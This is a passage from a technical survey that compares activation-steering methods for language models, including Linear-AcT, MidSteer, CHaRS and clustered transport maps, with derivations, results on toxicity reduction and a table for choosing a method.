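| MidSteer | Covariance between activations and concept labels | 8,192, plus 8.4 million from unlabelled text |
| Covariance matching | Means and covariances | 16.8 million |

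### One scale per coordinate

In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, which appeared at ICLR 2025, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) treat each coordinate as its own transport problem. In one dimension, the optimal map sends each source value to the target value of the same rank, so the median goes to the median and the largest value to the largest. Linear-AcT approximates this map by a straight line. Given $n$ values from each class, sorted in increasing order as $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$, it uses the slope $\omega$ and intercept $\beta$ that minimise

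$$\sum_i\big(b_{(i)}-\omega a_{(i)}-\beta\big)^2.$$

The solution has slope $\omega=\rho\,\sigma_t/\sigma_s$, where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the coordinate's standard deviations in the source and target classes and $\rho$ is the correlation between the sorted lists. (The printed formula divides by the target's variance instead of the source's, which inverts the ratio and is presumably a misprint.) If the coordinate's distribution has the same shape in both classes, $\rho$ is 1 and the standard deviations match. Otherwise the steered values vary too little. With a standard normal source and a target of −1 or +1, the slope is about 0.80 and the steered variance is about 0.64 instead of 1.

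Rodríguez and colleagues ignore correlations between activations for practical reasons. A large model has millions of activations across its layers, so they want a map that is easy to learn, small to store and fast to apply. Estimates of optimal transport also become less accurate as the dimension grows. They fit each layer's map to activations that earlier maps have already changed, so errors can accumulate. They typically have only hundreds of sentences, which is too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions.

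Rescaling each coordinate by the ratio of the sample standard deviations requires far fewer texts than a full covariance map. If both classes are Gaussian with identity covariance, the root-mean-square error of a steered activation is about $\sqrt{3D/n}$ with this rescaling, compared with $\sqrt{2D/n}$ for the mean shift. At $D=768$, the rescaling needs about 300 texts per class to reduce this error to a tenth of an activation's typical distance from its class mean, while the full matrix needs 38,400.

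Rodríguez and colleagues found that the standard deviations of individual coordinates in Gemma-2-2B differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences. This is direct evidence that the two classes have different covariances, but it doesn't show whether their correlations also differ. Linear-AcT reduces to the mean shift when the covariances differ only in their correlations.

When used to suppress a behaviour, Linear-AcT changes a coordinate only if its value lies within the range of the source sample. This prevents extrapolation into regions without data, but it is a poor way to restrict the map to inputs from the source class. If the source sample is toxic text, for example, most coordinates of a harmless text will also lie within its range, so the map will change them too.

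Rodríguez and colleagues name Activation Addition, Inference-Time Intervention and AURA, which dampens individual neurons, as competitors for toxicity. They don't include the full covariance map among these or among the eight earlier interventions in their overview. Linear-AcT and covariance matching address the same weakness of the mean shift, but nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of them.

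*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) keeps the per-coordinate map but gives more weight to target texts that strongly express the concept. It estimates how strongly a text does so by how much more the model would favour completions containing the concept after extra training on that text. The weighted maps outperformed existing transport methods at reducing toxicity, inducing chosen concepts and increasing truthfulness. Changing the weights on target texts can therefore improve steering without matching more moments. Weighting would be harder to combine with a full covariance map, because it reduces the effective sample size. If a tenth of the texts carry nearly all the weight, the covariance estimate is about as noisy as one from a tenth of the data.

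### Matching the covariance with a label

MidSteer also uses covariances, but its constraint concerns a different kind. Gaintseva and colleagues look at the covariance between the activation and a label $Z$ that is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for all others. If a share $p$ of texts have the concept, their mean is $\mu_c$ and the mean of all texts is $\mu$, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h,Z)=p\,(\mu_c-\mu).$$

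This is a rescaled difference of means. It contains no information about the shape of the class, so MidSteer matches only the mean.

Gaintseva and colleagues start from LEACE, which makes this covariance zero. Their first method, LEACE-Switch, reverses its sign instead. With two classes that together make up the whole dataset, the best map takes a step twice as long as LEACE's:

$$h\mapsto h-2\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

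where $\Sigma$ is again the pooled covariance. If the classes are equally frequent, their means change places. That is unsuitable for detoxification, because non-toxic activations move to the toxic side. With unequal frequencies, the means don't even land on each other. If nine texts in ten are non-toxic, the toxic mean overshoots the non-toxic one by $0.8\,\delta$.

MidSteer replaces one concept with another without requiring the reverse exchange. Let $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ be the labels of the source and target concepts, and let $c_s$ and $c_t$ be their covariances with the activation. The problem is

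$$\min_{A,\,b}\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Ah+b-h\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\operatorname{Cov}(Ah+b,Z_s)=\operatorname{Cov}(h,Z_t).$$

The steered activations must depend on the source label in the same way that the original activations depended on the target label. The objective averages over all texts, not only those in the source class.

Gaintseva and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, also for several pairs of concepts at once. For a single pair there is a shorter route. The constraint is $Ac_s=c_t$, and the best $b$ is $\mu-A\mu$, which leaves a cost of $\operatorname{tr}[(A-I)\Sigma(A-I)^\top]$. Set $N=(A-I)\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $u=\Sigma^{-1/2}c_s$. The cost is now the sum of the squared entries of $N$, and the constraint is $Nu=c_t-c_s$. Each row of $N$ must have a given inner product with $u$, and the shortest such row is a multiple of $u$. So $N=(c_t-c_s)u^\top/\lVert u\rVert^2$,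 and the map is

$$h\mapsto h+\frac{c_s^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c_s^\top\Sigma^{-1}c_s}\,(c_t-c_s).$$

The fraction is a linear score for the source concept. Suppose the pooled activations have mean zero and identity covariance, and that $c_s$ and $c_t$ have equal length and point along the first and second axes. The map then sends $(x,y)$ to $(0,x+y)$. A source activation at $(3,0)$ moves to $(0,3)$, while a target activation at $(0,3)$ stays there. The score therefore sets how far each activation moves, and a negative score reverses the direction.

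The map sends the source mean to

$$\mu+\frac{p_t}{p_s}\,(\mu_t-\mu),$$

where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the frequencies of the two concepts. If they are equal, it lands exactly on the target mean, as it does with the mean shift. If the two concepts divide the whole dataset between them, then $c_t=-c_s$ and MidSteer reduces to LEACE-Switch. Anyone who wants to steer in one direction only must therefore include enough texts that belong to neither class.

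Gaintseva and colleagues say that covariance matching aligns two distributions under Gaussian assumptions, whereas MidSteer replaces a concept and preserves the remaining linear structure. Covariance matching doesn't need the Gaussian assumption, but the two methods do differ in aim. MidSteer's objective includes the movement of all activations, so protecting unrelated text is part of its optimisation problem, while covariance matching includes only the movement of source activations and relies on a gate to protect everything else.

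MidSteer still needs a $D\times D$ covariance, but it doesn't depend on the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues estimate it once per model from 50,000 general prompts, though using more than 5,000 made little difference in a test on Llama-2-7B. Each new concept takes another 1,000 prompts and about a minute on one H100 processor. They build the map into the weights of the attention layers, so generation takes no extra compute.

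### What MidSteer achieved

The soft gate works well for concrete subjects. Gaintseva and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat from horses to motorcycles, and GPT-4o-mini rated each text's relevance to both subjects from 0 to 10. At strength 3, texts from horse prompts scored 0.1 for horses and 9.5 for motorcycles, while texts from motorcycle prompts still scored 9.8 for motorcycles. With LEACE-Switch at the same strength, texts from motorcycle prompts scored only 3.4 for motorcycles and 5.3 for horses. But stronger steering also affects related subjects. When the model was steered from dogs to cats at strength 5, the wolf score for wolf prompts fell from 9.5 to 6.3 and the cat score rose from 0 to 3.9.

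The toxicity experiment used helpfulness as the target concept and tested on openings that were already toxic. The Detoxify classifier gave the unsteered model's continuations an average score of 0.371.

| Strength | Ordinary steering | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.393 | 0.339 | 0.330 |
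| 5 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.281 |

At strength 5, MidSteer reduces toxicity by 24 per cent. Helpfulness stays at 0.117, and the scores for unrelated subjects don't fall. Ordinary steering at that strength raises toxicity slightly and ruins the text, and helpfulness drops to 0.029.

The baselines included neither covariance matching nor mean matching. "Ordinary steering" here means subtracting a multiple of the activation's component along the difference of means, whereas mean matching adds a constant vector. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether MidSteer is better or worse than either of the two maps that Singh and colleagues compared.

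The reduction also depends on a strength well above the one in the theorem. Strength 1 satisfies the constraint, but toxicity is then slightly higher than without steering. At strength 5, with equally frequent concepts, the map moves the source mean five times the distance to the target mean. The map is still the smallest change that reaches that point, but the point no longer corresponds to anything measured in helpful text. Such a high strength may be necessary because each attention layer adds its output to a running sum, and steering that output leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues steered the layers that bring the prompt into the image model SDXL, and there strength 1 was enough to turn horses into motorcycles.

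The benefit did not carry over to Qwen2.5-14B. Its unsteered score was 0.265, and MidSteer's best result was 0.245, nearly the same as LEACE-Switch's 0.244. MidSteer increased toxicity at three of the five strengths. The scores also jump up and down as strength changes on both models, so small differences between methods mean little.

### A different shift for each cluster

Linear-AcT and MidSteer each use a single affine map. Abdullaev and colleagues argue that one map is too crude because a concept can take several forms, each with its own region of activation space. The theory behind their method, CHaRS (Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering), models each class as a mixture of Gaussians.

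Exact transport between two such mixtures has no general formula. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore allow only couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures, which splits the problem into two levels. At the lower level, the best way to turn source component $k$ into target component $l$ is the covariance-matching map between them, $T_{kl}$. At the upper level, a transport plan decides how much of each source component goes to each target component, at a cost given by the squared transport distances between them. If $\gamma_{kl}$ is the amount sent from $k$ to $l$, $p_k$ the size of component $k$, and $P(k\mid h)$ the probability that $h$ came from it, the combined map is

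$$\hat T(h)=\sum_{k,l}P(k\mid h)\,\frac{\gamma_{kl}}{p_k}\,T_{kl}(h).$$

CHaRS is in theory covariance matching applied locally, but Abdullaev and colleagues drop the covariances in practice because these matrices are large and noisy in high dimensions and make the computation unstable. They find the clusters with k-means and compute the plan from the distances between cluster centres. Each activation then moves by a weighted average of the cluster shifts, with more weight on nearby clusters.

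Moving the cluster centres still corrects part of the covariance. The covariance of a class is the sum of the average covariance within its clusters and the covariance of the cluster centres. Moving the centres changes only the second part, which spans at most three directions when there are four clusters. CHaRS therefore leaves most of the covariance uncorrected and corrects it only along a few directions in which whole groups of texts differ.

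The way CHaRS pairs the clusters can undo the benefit. For example, the source clusters might be at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the target clusters at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, an arrangement that the full covariance map also handles badly. Each source centre is equally far from both target centres. The transport problem in CHaRS includes an entropy term that favours spreading the mass, so each source cluster sends half of its mass to each target. The average destination is the origin, so both source clusters would move there, even though the target class has no points there. Exact ties like this are rare, but a strong entropy term has much the same effect when the distances are similar.

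Abdullaev and colleagues report that CHaRS reduces toxic output more than earlier methods that fit their maps layer by layer, without raising perplexity. But on this task they compared it with Linear-AcT, not a plain shift, so the result can't show what the clusters add to the difference of means.

### Clustered maps against a plain shift

In October 2026, Makarov (2026) supplied the missing comparison in *One Vector or Many?*. It begins with an identity. Let $D_i$ be the shift of source cluster $i$ and $p_i$ the cluster's share of the source texts. Then

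$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\delta,$$

whatever the transport plan. The plan moves all of the source mass and fills each target cluster exactly to its size, so the average starting point is $\mu_s$ and the average destination is $\mu_t$. A clustered map can therefore differ from the mean shift only where an activation's weights on the clusters differ from the cluster sizes.

CHaRS hardly differs from a plain shift with the default settings of its released code, which include four clusters fitted to text averages. Makarov steered Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B at every layer with each method and ran eight preplanned equivalence tests, covering toxicity and perplexity on both models at two strengths. The two methods were equivalent in all eight, within margins of 10 per cent for toxicity and 2 per cent for perplexity. When Makarov steered only one layer, at strength 2, the methods produced identical continuations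 for about half of the prompts.

Makarov then built a version that could depart from the shift. It has 32 clusters fitted to individual tokens, a plan that pairs each cluster with only a few nearby ones, and weights that strongly favour an activation's nearest clusters. At strength 3 on a single layer, the plain shift already removes 76 to 85 per cent of the toxicity. The clustered map leaves less of the remainder:

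| Comparison with the shift at strength 3 | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity left by the clustered map | 37–39% less | 51–61% less |
| Other toxicity classifiers that confirm the gain | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

At equal strength, the clustered map also has a somewhat higher perplexity than the shift. Makarov therefore raised the strength of the shift until it left as little toxicity as the clustered map, and the clustered map was then slightly more fluent. So the clustered map has a better trade-off between toxicity and fluency, but its advantage is smaller than the comparison at equal strength suggests. Nobody seems to have tested the full covariance map this way.

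The reason for the improvement is uncertain. Makarov also tested a version with nearly equal weights on all 32 clusters, which pushes every token in almost the same way. It still left 14 to 30 per cent less toxicity than the shift. This push is roughly the unweighted average of the cluster shifts, so a small cluster counts as much as a large one. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better single vector rather than from treating tokens differently. However, blurring the plan with the stronger entropy term from the CHaRS code, with no other change, caused the 32-cluster map to destroy the text at strength 3.

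The study also covers quantization, which compresses a model's weights to save memory and slightly changes its activations. With eight-bit (INT8) or four-bit (NF4) weights, the 32-cluster map still removed 88 to 92 per cent of the toxicity at strength 3, more than the shift did. A map fitted at full precision also worked on the four-bit model without refitting. The 95 per cent confidence intervals put any toxicity this added at no more than 14 per cent of what the shift leaves. A full covariance map may be more sensitive to quantization, because it greatly stretches directions in which the source class hardly varies, and would stretch the rounding noise there too. Anyone who transfers one to a quantized model should check its held-out covariances again.

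### Masked diffusion models

The most favourable recent result for matching second moments comes from masked diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks, predict them all, keep some of the predictions and repeat the process with the remaining blanks, rather than writing from left to right. In *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models*, Lek and colleagues (2026) fit an affine map between the pooled activations of contrasting prompts, matching their first and second moments. The map raised instruction-following accuracy by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points across LLaDA-Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream-Instruct.

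It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from matching the covariance. The abstract gives no separate result for a mean shift, which is a special case of the same framework, so the mean alone might account for most of the gain. It is also unclear whether the "lightweight" map uses a full matrix or one scale per coordinate, since matching second moments could mean either. Both kinds of map can be merged into the model's weights, so the lack of extra computation during generation doesn't show which one was used.

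Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) used both a mean shift and a per-coordinate affine map on LLaDA models in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*. They were studying which predictions the model should keep at each step, so they held each map at a single strength. They say they don't claim these settings show the best either method can do, so their results can't be used to rank the two.

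### Making the choice

The sensible baseline is a mean shift at several strengths, with and without a gate. Covariance matching also moves the source class by $\delta$ on average, and the other maps in this section do so at least approximately at their basic strength. A more complicated map is worth using only if it trades off the intended effect against side effects better than this baseline does.

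The next things to check are the gate and the sample size, because either can rule out a full matrix, however much the covariances differ. If two rows of the table point to different maps, it is safer to try the simpler one first.

| Consideration | Situation | Map to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | A few hundred texts per class | Mean shift, or one scale per coordinate | The full covariances are too noisy |
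| Sample size | A few thousand texts per class | Covariance matching in a small subspace, mean shift elsewhere | Fewer dimensions need fewer texts |
| Sample size | At least 50 texts per dimension in each class | Full covariance matching is feasible | Estimation error is roughly a tenth of the typical distance from the class mean |
| Unequal covariances | No difference beyond sampling noise, and equal traces | Mean shift | A full matrix would mostly fit noise |
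| Unequal covariances | Only the total variance differs | Mean shift with one rescaling | A single number corrects it |
| Unequal covariances | Shape or tilt clearly differs on held-out texts | Covariance matching | Simpler maps leave the correlations unmatched |
| Clusters | Distinct clusters with clear counterparts in the target class | Clustered shifts, with a sharp plan and weights that favour the nearest clusters | A single matrix can press separate clusters together |
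| Gate | A reliable gate for the activations to be steered | Mean shift or covariance matching | The gate protects other text |
| Gate | No reliable gate | MidSteer, or a moderate mean shift | An ungated covariance map distorts other text |
| Side effects | Almost none acceptable | Gated mean shift | It did the least damage to ordinary text in GPT-2 |
| Side effects | Some acceptable | The map with the largest intended effect at that level of damage | Comparisons at equal strength favour maps that push harder |
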